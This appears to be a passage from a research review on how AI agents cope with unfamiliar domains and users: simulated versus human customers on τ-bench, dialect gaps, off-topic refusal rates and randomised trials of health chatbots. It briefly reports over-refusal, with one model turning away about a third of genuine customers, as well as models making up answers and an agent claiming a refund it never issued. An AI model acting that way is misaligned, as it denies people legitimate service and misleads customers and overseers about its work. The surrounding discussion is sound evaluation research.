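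A score in a new domain is hard to interpret without the score from before training. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) report that an agent trained on airline tasks completed 77.4% of retail tasks and 32.0% of telecom tasks. They give no scores from before training for either domain, so readers can't tell whether the training helped, had no effect or did harm.

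Results from outside customer service suggest that small retained gains are common. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning in one of five environments, including WebShop and ALFWorld, and tested them in all five. On average, the 7B model gained 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3 points in the others, a retained gain of 0.08. Training on BabyAI, a grid-world game, lowered its WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3.

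New tasks in a familiar environment were much less of a problem. Training the 7B model only on WebShop's easy tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The environments differ in actions and page layouts as well as topics, though, so this experiment can't show which of these differences the model failed to adapt to.

Training on a similar topic does not always carry over best. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, prepared agents based on Llama 3.1 8B for the science laboratory of SciWorld better than training on ALFWorld's household chores did, even though the chores involve actions similar to SciWorld's. They attribute this to the amount of information and planning an environment involves, but with only four environments, many other explanations would fit. They tested the role of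 information by adding irrelevant details to the training environments, and performance in other environments improved.

Some experiments on service agents are more encouraging. *Evaluating and Enhancing Out-of-Domain Generalization of Task-Oriented Dialog Systems for Task Completion* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on conversations from several services handled new services better than large proprietary models that were only prompted. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes an agent trained in a simulated customer-support department. Its score improved by 7.4% on τ²-bench's retail tasks and rose from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a set of very different office and software tasks.

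*Empowering LLMs in Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2025) removed one service at a time from the training data and found little loss in overall performance, except when the missing service was hotels or trains. The overall score is a weak test of how well a model handles a missing service, because most of the services included in the score were still in the training data.

Another approach leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate adviser. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), an adviser trained on question-answering tasks raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 50.3% to 58.1% on retail tasks and from 74.4% to 78.1% on airline tasks. The tests had 40 retail and 20 airline tasks, so the airline gain amounts to less than one task. A differently trained adviser lowered the same agent's score on a web-research test by 4 points.

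### Requests outside the agent's remit

Sometimes an agent should decline to handle a new topic. A bank's agent should decline a customer's request for medical advice, but it should try to help when the customer moves from one banking request to another.

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, built 21 single-purpose agents, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler, by giving each model a system prompt with allowed and forbidden topics. They asked each agent questions within its remit, along with 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. They also disguised the exam questions to look relevant. These are the results in English:

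| Model | Relevant questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

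A high refusal rate is useful only if the agent still serves genuine customers. If 50 out of 1,000 messages were off-topic, then at these rates Llama 3.1 8B would answer about 37 of them and turn away about 5 genuine customers. GPT-4o mini would answer only 1 but turn away about 335 genuine customers, which most companies would consider much worse.

A single mistake can also affect the rest of the conversation. Llama 3.3 70B, acting as a human-resources assistant, normally refused 99.6% of the plain off-topic questions. After it answered one disguised question, it refused 53.0% of them.

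The disguised questions are closer to an attack than to ordinary customer behaviour, and few customers would ask a bank a plain exam question. Claude 3.5 Haiku did far better on the disguised questions, which suggests that the multiple-choice format itself affected some models. Real off-topic requests are often closer to the agent's work. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes questions that relate to the agent's task but that the agent lacks the information to answer, so it may make something up.

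In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) worked with a commercial system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. A small classifier sorts each request into one of the supported types. If the classifier is uncertain, a fine-tuned language model decides whether the request is out of scope. The tests included real out-of-scope requests from the system's users. This design saves money because the larger model runs only on the uncertain cases, but it misses out-of-scope requests that the classifier confidently assigns to a supported type.

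### From small models to large ones

The LENS results apply most directly to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its own chat logs. The three base models had no earlier training as assistants, so they learned much of how to answer requests from 5,000 or 10,000 prompts, all from one population. A large general model learns how to answer requests from far more varied examples, and a company that uses one usually adds only a prompt.

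In LENS, the larger model lost about as often as the smaller one in comparisons between user groups. Qwen2.5 14B lost 89% of them, and the 7B version lost 88%. But the 14B model was compared with another 14B model, so its answers could have been better than the 7B model's and still have lost. Results from 7B and 14B models are also weak evidence about models many times larger.

In tests by Zhao and colleagues in 2025, GPT-4.1, a large general model, completed 70.2% of τ²-bench's retail tasks but only 38.9% of the telecom ones. Five newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not show this weakness in telecom. *XYEval* (2026) reports that they completed 81 to 90% of the retail tasks and 88 to 97% of the telecom tasks.

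This could mean that the newer models cope better with unfamiliar topics, or that telecom was no longer unfamiliar, since τ²-bench had been public for about a year and developers may have trained on similar tasks. Distinguishing these explanations would require leaving a service out of a large model's training and then testing the model on it, which only the developers could do.

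## Studies that replace simulated customers with people

In most of the customer-service tests described so far, a language model played the customer. Two 2026 studies on τ-bench replaced the simulated customer with people and kept the agent, the tools and the automatic grading the same.

Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to test a GPT-4o agent on 18 retail tasks. Each participant attempted four of the tasks in a chat window, two from the harder half and two from the easier half. The researchers told participants what the customer wanted, without giving a name or personality, and asked them to write as they normally would.

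For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to try all 165 retail and airline tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-5.2. Three people attempted each task. They then ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 different user simulators.

### Dialect, age and country

Within the United States, Seshadri and colleagues compared White participants who mostly spoke Standard American English with Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with Standard American English speakers and 39.4% with AAVE speakers.

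| Success by age | 18–34 | 35–54 | 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 49.2% | 52.2% | 52.1% |
| AAVE | 41.0% | 39.9% | 33.4% |

An overall gap this large would rarely arise by chance. After adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, speakers of Standard American English still had about 1.8 times the odds of success.

The evidence that the gap widens with age is weaker. Most groups had about 40 people, but the oldest AAVE group had only 22, who held about 88 conversations. If each conversation counts as independent, the gap is 19 points in the oldest group, with a margin of error of about 13, and 8 points in the youngest, with a margin of about 11. The two gaps differ by 10.5 points, with a margin of about 17. The agent very probably did worse with older AAVE speakers than with other older customers, but the steady widening could be due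 to chance.

Seshadri and colleagues found no significant differences between countries. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded in 46.2% of tasks in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya. With about 40 people in each country, the study could easily have missed a real difference of several percentage points.

The cause of the dialect gap is unclear. AAVE speakers' messages were about as long, as polite and as likely to contain a question as those of the other American participants. The agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong model, in 39.0% of tasks with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English.

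The study had no human agents for comparison, so it can't show whether the gap is due to brittleness. If a participant left out a detail from the instructions, no agent could have supplied it. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the participant alone for 62.2% of them and the agent alone for 24.5%, but they did not break these figures down by dialect. To isolate the effect of dialect, researchers could rewrite the same messages in the other dialect, keeping every detail, and give both versions to the agent.

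### How well simulators predict success with people

Seshadri and colleagues measure a simulator's accuracy with a calibration error. The formula resembles the one for an agent's stated confidence, but it uses the success rate with simulated customers as the prediction and the success rate with people as the outcome. The researchers sort tasks into difficulty levels and compare the two rates at each level:

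$$\text{simulator calibration error} = \sum_i w_i\,\left|h_i - m_i\right|$$

Here $h_i$ is the success rate with people at level $i$, $m_i$ is the rate with the simulator, and $w_i$ is the share of the human conversations at that level.

A simulator can match the agent's average success with people while being wrong about easy and hard tasks separately. If it predicts 20% success on hard tasks and 80% on easy ones, but the agent achieves 40% and 60% with people, both averages are 50% when there are equal numbers of each, yet the calibration error is 20 points. The agent's average success was 45.2% with the American participants and 50.0% with the simulator, a difference of 4.8 points, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. This error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for AAVE speakers, so the simulator predicted the agent's success with AAVE speakers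 less accurately.

The choice of simulator also affects the score. On all 115 retail tasks, the GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that upgraded its simulator between two tests could mistake such a rise for an improvement in its agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after τ-bench, so part of the rise may come from its having seen the tasks in training.

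In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them, though the usual gap was smaller. It succeeded less often with four small models fine-tuned to imitate people than with people themselves. Zhou and colleagues think this is because the models followed the task instructions poorly. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent.

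Zhou and colleagues also calculated how well one group of people predicts the agent's success with another, as a baseline for the simulators' calibration error. The error between the two groups was 8.1 points. The best simulators did about as well by this measure, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet also at 8.1. Of the 31 simulators, 25 had errors between 8 and 16 points, and the worst, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had an error of 33.9.

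### The hardest tasks

The two studies seem to disagree about hard tasks. Zhou and colleagues describe simulators as an "easy mode" that makes agents look better than they are, but Seshadri and colleagues found that their simulator understated success on the hardest tasks. The agent failed three tasks in all five runs with the simulator but succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at them with American participants. On the three tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

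Regression to the mean could explain part of this, because Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs both to sort the tasks and to report the agent's success rate with the simulator. An agent with a 20% chance of completing a task with the simulator will fail all five runs about a third of the time ($0.8^5 = 0.33$). The task then goes into the 0% group and looks harder than it is. Success would probably rise if the runs were repeated with the same simulator.

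The size of the effect depends on how difficult the tasks really are. If their true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a task with $k$ successes in five runs has an expected true rate of

$$\frac{k+1}{7}$$

For tasks with no successes, the expected rate is 14%, so regression to the mean would explain nearly half of the 30.8%. For tasks with three successes, the expected rate is 57%, so regression explains very little of the fall from 60% to 39.0%. But there were only three tasks at each level, so a single task that people almost always failed could have caused that fall.

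Under the same assumption, even a perfect simulator would have a calibration error of about 8.6 points because of how the researchers sorted the tasks. That is more than half of the 15.1 points for all American participants and most of the 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English, but less than half of the 20.3 for AAVE speakers.

Seshadri and colleagues later reran the simulator with an instruction to be less polite, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. They concluded that difficulty is sensitive to the simulator's prompt. But if true success rates are spread evenly, repeating the five runs with the original prompt would also move about 11 tasks.

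The same problem affects their test of national personas, such as a customer named Ramesh from Mumbai. These personas lowered the calibration error by 7.9 points for Indian participants and raised it by 8.6 for Kenyan ones. Because the researchers re-sorted the tasks each time, some or all of these changes could be noise. Sorting the tasks by one set of runs and comparing people with a second set would avoid this.

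Zhou and colleagues largely avoided this problem by defining a task's difficulty as its average success over all 31 simulators, so luck in a few runs matters much less. The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. In both, average success was higher with the usual kind of simulator than with people. The evidence that simulators make hard tasks harder comes from three tasks, and the sorting exaggerates the effect.

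### How simulated customers behave

Simulated customers are more polite and less varied than people. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, 49.0% of messages from GPT-4o playing the customer contained a word such as "please" or "thanks", compared with 15.3% of people's messages. Three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's. Seshadri and colleagues also found that the simulator sent about twice as many polite messages as people did, but its messages were about the same length on average. Simulators may therefore differ from people more in how much their messages vary than in how much they write.

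Simulated customers also tend to give the details an agent needs sooner and more clearly than people do. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. A human participant answered a request for identification with "Daiki Johnson 80273", got an error, tried a username instead and later said "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. That conversation took eight turns, compared with three when GPT-4o played the customer. GPT-4o gave the name and postcode in a full sentence, said it did not have the order number, and then confirmed the return and the refund method in one message.

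People complain more bluntly than simulated customers when something goes wrong. After an agent brought up the wrong flight booking, a participant replied "Wrong reservation" twice. In the same task, a customer simulated by GPT-4o apologised for not knowing which booking it needed and told the agent to add three bags to the one the agent had found.

Simulated users that complain too little can hide differences between agents. A different team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), describes one such case in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. A simulated user asked for a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced both image files, while another only wrote prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

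Real chat logs, in which people pursue their own goals, show similar differences. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared 100,000 pairs of real and simulated conversations based on WildChat, which Seegmiller and Preum also used for their training experiments. The simulated messages only weakly resembled the real ones in English, Chinese and Russian. The resemblance was closer for people who already wrote like the model, which could be one reason a simulator predicts an agent's success better for some groups than others.

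Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, had seven simulators attempt the tasks from 1,000 real conversations in WildChat and a similar collection. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told only to act as a human user, and 2,102 when also given a description of the person. Most of the simulators made fewer language errors than people. Simulated users also gave much more positive feedback and revealed more about themselves, such as their plans and relationships. Tests that used only these simulators would include few vague requests.

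### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine these differences into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. Four of its six parts compare behaviour: style, how the customer gives information, how the customer asks for or signals a need for clarification, and reactions to errors. Each part averages several measures, such as the share of polite messages. For a measure with value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, the score is

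$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a similarity of 48. The fifth part is 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points. The sixth measures how closely the simulated customer's ratings, for example of the agent's efficiency, match those of people who did the same task. The index is the average of the six parts.

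When Zhou and colleagues compared one group of people with another, people scored 92.7 on the index. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and GPT-4o scored 71.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error but scored only 60.3 because its messages were unlike people's. Calibration error is therefore more useful than the index to a company that only wants to know how often its agent will succeed.

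The behavioural measures are also rough. Zhou and colleagues count words and patterns, so they may count a customer who writes "instead" as changing strategy after an error when there was no error. Most of the measures compare averages, so a simulator could match people's average politeness even if all its customers were equally polite.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested whether such measures can detect a bad simulator. They planted ten faults in simulated users, including approving broken work, pursuing the wrong goal and favouring one agent, and checked whether each measure scored the faulty version lower. The behavioural part of the index detected none of the ten faults, while measures from three other research groups detected five or six.

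Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also built a set of measures that detected all ten planted faults, but they had designed the faults too, which gave their measures an advantage. One fault cut conversations short, which improved some scores by making the length more realistic, because the normal simulator wrote more messages than real users did. The tests involved people building things such as apps and games with an agent, so the results may differ for customer service.

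Making a simulator sound more human does not reliably improve its predictions. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in a test that reused 483 of the human conversations, in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customer without a persona, the agent's success rate differed from that by 21 points. Personas from the PPol method scored highest on one measure of natural behaviour but widened the gap to 34 points. The paper's own method, which learns communication styles from real conversations, narrowed it to 12. With GPT-5.4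 Mini as the customer, the success rate without a persona was already within 9 points of the human figure, and the paper's method did no better.

Even a simulator with the right average may be wrong about individual conversations. Kantharuban and Mueller also checked whether each simulated conversation had the same outcome as the human one it copied. The best score was 0.62, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5.

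### Automatic grades and participants' judgments

All the success rates above come from τ-bench's automatic grading. Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had completed their task. Participants judged 70.6% of the tasks graded as failures to be successful, and 33% of those graded as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

The program graded 63.6% of conversations as successes, so these figures imply that it and the participants disagreed about nearly half of all conversations. The overall success rates don't show this because the two kinds of disagreement nearly cancel out. The participants judged the agent successful in about 68% of conversations, only 4 or 5 points more than the program did.

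Neither judgment is fully reliable. Participants could not see the database, so an agent that said it had issued a refund would seem successful even if it had not. They might also have been pleased with a refund that the shop's policy forbids. The grading program used the original answer keys, which have known faults. The estimates by Cuadron and colleagues imply that even a perfect agent would fail about 15% of these 165 tasks, which could account for up to two-fifths of the failures the program recorded.

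Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as success, since a customer may not see a correct refusal as a success even if the shop does. When participants answered that the agent had not done what they wanted because of a policy, but had explained the policy clearly, the program graded 81% of the conversations as successes.

A success rate of 63.6% therefore measures how often the agent met the answer key's requirements, not how many customers got what they needed. Comparisons between groups are more reliable than the rates because every group faces the same answer keys, but the gap between AAVE speakers and speakers of Standard American English could be larger or smaller if the customers did the grading. Participants also gave nearly the same ratings for efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again whether the conversation was graded a success or a failure. A shop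 that chooses the agent with the best τ-bench score could therefore issue fewer wrong refunds without making its customers any happier.

### Shoppers with their own tastes

Outside readers may not be able to tell what the customer thought either. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations between 897 paid participants and a clothing-shop assistant at Google. The participants shopped as if for themselves and afterwards rated their satisfaction and frustration at each turn. Outside readers' satisfaction ratings correlated at only 0.16 with the shoppers' own, and a language model's at 0.17. The readers' and the model's ratings correlated with each other at 0.58. A language-model judge that agrees with human reviewers can therefore still be wrong about how customers feel.

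ConvApparel also tests simulators under a distribution shift. Meshi and colleagues sent about a fifth of the tasks to a deliberately bad assistant without telling the shoppers. This assistant misread keywords and drifted into trivia, and shoppers reported frustration with it more than twice as often as with the other assistant. The researchers then built three simulators. One had only written instructions, one also saw three similar real conversations at each turn, and one was a Gemini 2.5 Flash model fine-tuned on the shoppers' messages.

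The two simulators based on real conversations used only conversations with the good assistant, and then talked to the bad one. They expressed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people had. The simulator with written instructions mostly stayed polite and patient, even though those instructions included leaving if it became too annoyed. Companies use simulators to test new agents, so this result supports using real conversations more strongly than a match under familiar conditions would. However, it covers only one kind of bad assistant, and a shop may have no conversations to use before launch.

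All three simulators were still easy to detect. A trained classifier told simulated conversations from real ones with 99% accuracy, and a much simpler one that used only words and word pairs reached 92%. The simulators could be useful despite this, since a difference in word choice may not affect whether an agent completes a task.

### The limits of role-play

Participants in the τ-bench studies got their goal from an instruction sheet, so they could forget what they were supposed to want, which a real customer returning a purchase would not. But they also had their details in front of them and no reason to lose interest, which can make them easier to serve than real customers.

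In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied 2,790 sales conversations between an AI agent and users of a Chinese matchmaking service, who could lose interest. Chen gave a simulator the beginning of a real conversation and had it write the customer's next message. A language model then classified both the real message and the simulated one.

Among customers who did not buy, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The simulated customers spent more time considering the offer. The simulator matched customers who did buy almost exactly. When Chen told the simulator it could be bored or impatient, it became more negative overall, but mostly with the wrong customers. A person following τ-bench's instructions cannot show this kind of disengagement either, so replacing the simulator with role-playing participants fixes only part of the problem.

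Quality checks may also have made the participants look more cooperative than real customers. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which people had played their role badly or answered the survey carelessly. It rejected 6 of 40 conversations that one researcher had judged good. If it was more likely to reject confused or terse customers, the remaining ones would be easier to serve, and the true gap between people and simulators would be larger than the measured one.

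Each τ-bench study also tested only one agent with people. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer agents may cope better with AAVE or with missing details. Zhou and colleagues tried a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only with simulated customers. Their ranking of simulators stayed mostly the same, but this does not show how people would have behaved with that agent.

### The case for keeping simulators

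Simulators are cheap and repeatable, whereas Meshi and Goldman (2026), of Google Research, call live testing with people "prohibitively expensive". Simulators may also rank two agents correctly even if they give the wrong success rate for both. For example, an error that adds 10 points to every agent's score leaves the ranking unchanged. The τ-bench studies cannot test this argument because each used only one agent, but other research can.

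On tutoring and writing tasks, *SimulatorArena* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.7 between people's ratings of AI assistants and those from simulators given profiles of real users. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), GPT-4.1 did better working with a simulated person than working alone. It improved with all four simulators, though the size of the gain varied.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared simulators' rankings of nine agents with a ranking based on real users' reactions. The best simulator for this purpose, adapted from SimulatorArena, had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the real-user ranking, equivalent to ordering 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 behaved more like real users overall, but its correlation was only 0.44, equivalent to 26 pairs. Guessing would order about 18 pairs correctly.

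Simulators can be less reliable when systems are close in quality. *AutoSim* (2026) ranked twelve search systems, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.66 with the official one from NIST, the US standards agency. Among the six systems closest in quality, the correlation was 0.33 on the 2023 test and 0.87 on the 2024 test, so a simulator that ranks similar systems well on one year's test may not on another's.

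Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. If agents succeed about 65% of the time, detecting a 10-point difference between two of them requires testing each in at least 175 conversations with people. A 3-point difference requires more than 1,900 per agent, which few companies would pay for. A simulator may not rank two such similar agents reliably enough to replace conversations with people.

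## Randomised trials of health chatbots

Health chatbots usually give advice rather than act, so they help only if the user draws the right conclusion from what they say. They do very well on written cases, in which a doctor has set out the patient's symptoms in full. Members of the public describe symptoms in their own words and often don't know which details matter, so moving from written cases to their messages is a distribution shift in users.

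A randomised trial assigns people to a chatbot or an alternative by chance, so the groups differ in age, education and health at the start only by luck. A large difference in their results is therefore good evidence that the chatbot caused it.

### Chatbots against ordinary searching

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant played the patient in up to two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. The scenarios also described the patient's lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out which details were relevant.

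Participants chose the health service they needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and listed every medical condition they thought relevant. The three doctors who wrote the scenarios had agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors listed the plausible conditions, and a participant's list counted as correct if it included at least one of those conditions.

Three groups used chatbots based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. Command R+ searched the web before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

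When Bean and colleagues gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a retention ratio of at most 0.36. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants using the models, which implies a success rate of a little under half.

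Choosing the right service matters more for a patient's safety than naming the condition. The models alone chose the right service 56.3% of the time. Participants did so about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between those who used a chatbot and those who didn't. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is nearly 6 points, so the chatbots may still have had a modest benefit or harm.

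Because participants were assigned at random, the results cannot be explained by people who are worse at judging symptoms preferring chatbots. The comparison between models alone and models with users is less secure. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that listed more would have had more chances of a match. Some of the drop from the 94.9% that models achieved alone could therefore come from the scoring.

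The participants were also acting as patients, and real patients could do better or worse. Participants could reread their symptoms, which real patients can't do, but they couldn't feel them or answer questions that the scenario didn't cover, and they weren't in pain or frightened.

Participants who used GPT-4o did worse than the control group at naming medical conditions, but they were more likely to say they would recommend chatbots for medical purposes.

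### Where the right answer was lost

To find out where the models' knowledge was lost, Bean and colleagues checked whether each conversation mentioned a relevant condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

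On average, the rate of identifying a relevant condition fell by about 26 percentage points from the model alone to the model in conversation, and by at least 34 more from the conversation to the participants' final answers. Command R+ had the lowest rate alone and the highest in conversation, though its lead in conversation is small enough to be due to chance.

Missing information partly explains why the models sometimes failed to mention a relevant condition. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

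The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, the model focused on a minor term in the participant's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In another case, a model gave a participant in the UK both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Two participants described the headache scenario to GPT-4o in similar words, including the stiff neck and the sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. The second answer was correct because the scenario describes bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but there was an important difference between the messages: only the second participant wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. A doctor would probably have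 asked the first participant how the headache started, and would have been worried by the stiff neck in any case.

Participants often left a relevant condition out of their answer even after the model had mentioned it. However, the models also suggested many incorrect conditions. They suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally named, 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions, and the models evidently gave them little help in choosing.

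Whether these results count as brittleness depends on how well a competent person would have done, and no doctor interviewed the participants. There is some reason to think a doctor would have lost less accuracy. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha et al., 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new hospital outpatients. After reading the referral letter and questioning the patient, doctors reached the diagnosis they finally accepted in 66 cases. The comparison is rough because those doctors had a colleague's letter and a real patient in the room.

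### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Developers would like to find such failures before release without recruiting a thousand people. Bean and colleagues checked whether either of two cheaper tests would have predicted their results.

The researchers selected 236 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions, that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. The models usually passed. Their exam scores were higher than participants' scores in 56 of 60 comparisons, and participants sometimes scored under 20% on a scenario even when the model scored over 80% on the matching questions. Exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with participants' scores. Small samples may partly explain the lack of correlation, since the tinnitus scenario had only six matching questions, but they cannot explain why the exam scores were so much higher.

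The other test replaced each participant with GPT-4o, which was instructed to play a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language and consult the chatbot before answering the same two questions. The test included 300 conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario.

| | Model alone | Simulated patients | Human participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition named | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
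| Right service chosen | 56.3% | 57.3% | about 43% |

The simulated patients reproduced more than half of the loss in naming conditions but none of the loss in choosing a service. This may be because GPT-4o still has its medical knowledge when told to pretend it doesn't. A simulated patient can judge between a right and a wrong suggestion much better than most people can.

Simulated customers in service tasks had a similar bias, but the error for most of them was between 8 and 16 points. Here it was at least 26 points for conditions and about 14 for the choice of service. Unlike a customer returning a kettle, who only has to pass on facts, a patient also has to evaluate the reply, so a simulator can be unrealistic in another way.

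A biased simulator could still be useful if it identified the scenarios that people find hard. To test this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line predicting participants' scores from simulated ones. For naming conditions, the slopes for the three models were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores did not detectably predict participants' scores. For choosing a service, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20.

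These positive slopes are less conclusive. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients either all chose the right service or all chose a wrong one. If people succeeded 60% of the time where the simulator always succeeds and 30% of the time where it always fails, the slope would be only 0.3, even though the simulator had correctly separated the easier scenarios from the harder ones. The data show that the simulator's success rates are wrong, but they can't establish how well it ranks scenarios by how often people choose the right service. There were ten scenarios per model, and the margins of error on the slopes ran from 0.25 to 0.38.

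### Chatbots that lead the interview

If people leave out important symptoms, a chatbot could ask for them, but most general chatbots in 2025 did not. In a Google study, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), an ordinary chatbot asked no question in 90.1% of its first replies to people's own health questions, compared with 4.2% for a version designed to ask about the person's situation.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such questions make the diagnosis more accurate. From June 2025 to April 2026, Google offered a research chatbot in the app for its Fitbit activity trackers. In the United States, 13,917 people completed at least one conversation about symptoms they really had. The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash for everyone, but each person was randomly assigned a version with one of five sets of instructions.

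| Design | How the conversation went |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | The user led, and the chatbot had no instruction to ask for more |
| Fixed questions | The chatbot asked standard medical questions about matters such as the location, timing and severity of symptoms, in at most six turns |
| Flexible questions | The chatbot sought the same information but could rephrase or skip questions |
| Dynamic, running list | The chatbot chose its own questions and gave a list of possible diagnoses at every turn |
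| Dynamic, final list | The chatbot chose its own questions and gave a list only at the end |

The measure was top-five accuracy, the share of cases in which the chatbot's five suggestions included the diagnosis the participant reported receiving from a clinician. A panel of three family doctors judged whether the diagnoses matched in 517 conversations.

All four interview designs were more accurate than the ordinary chat. The two with standard questions had a combined accuracy of 77.5%, and the two with dynamic questions 72.1%. Breda and colleagues report an average improvement of 27.57% over the ordinary chat. If that is a relative increase, which fits their significance tests, the ordinary chat's accuracy was about 59%. The gap between standard and dynamic questions could be due to chance, so the trial supports asking questions but provides little evidence about which kind works better.

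Users do not always answer a chatbot's follow-up questions. One participant opened with "Fatigue". The chatbot asked how long it had lasted, how severe it was and whether there were other symptoms, and the participant replied "Headache". The participant later reported a diagnosis of Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid disorder. The doctor who reviewed the conversation thought it did not contain enough information to support that diagnosis.

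Random assignment protects less against bias here than in the trial by Bean and colleagues. About 40,000 people enrolled and were randomly assigned to a design, but randomisation did not determine which of them finished a conversation, saw a doctor, reported the diagnosis and ended up among the 517. If long interviews put off people with vague complaints, the interview designs would look better than they are. Breda and colleagues also removed conversations that held too little information for any diagnosis. These may have been mostly ordinary chats, so removing them could have had the opposite effect.

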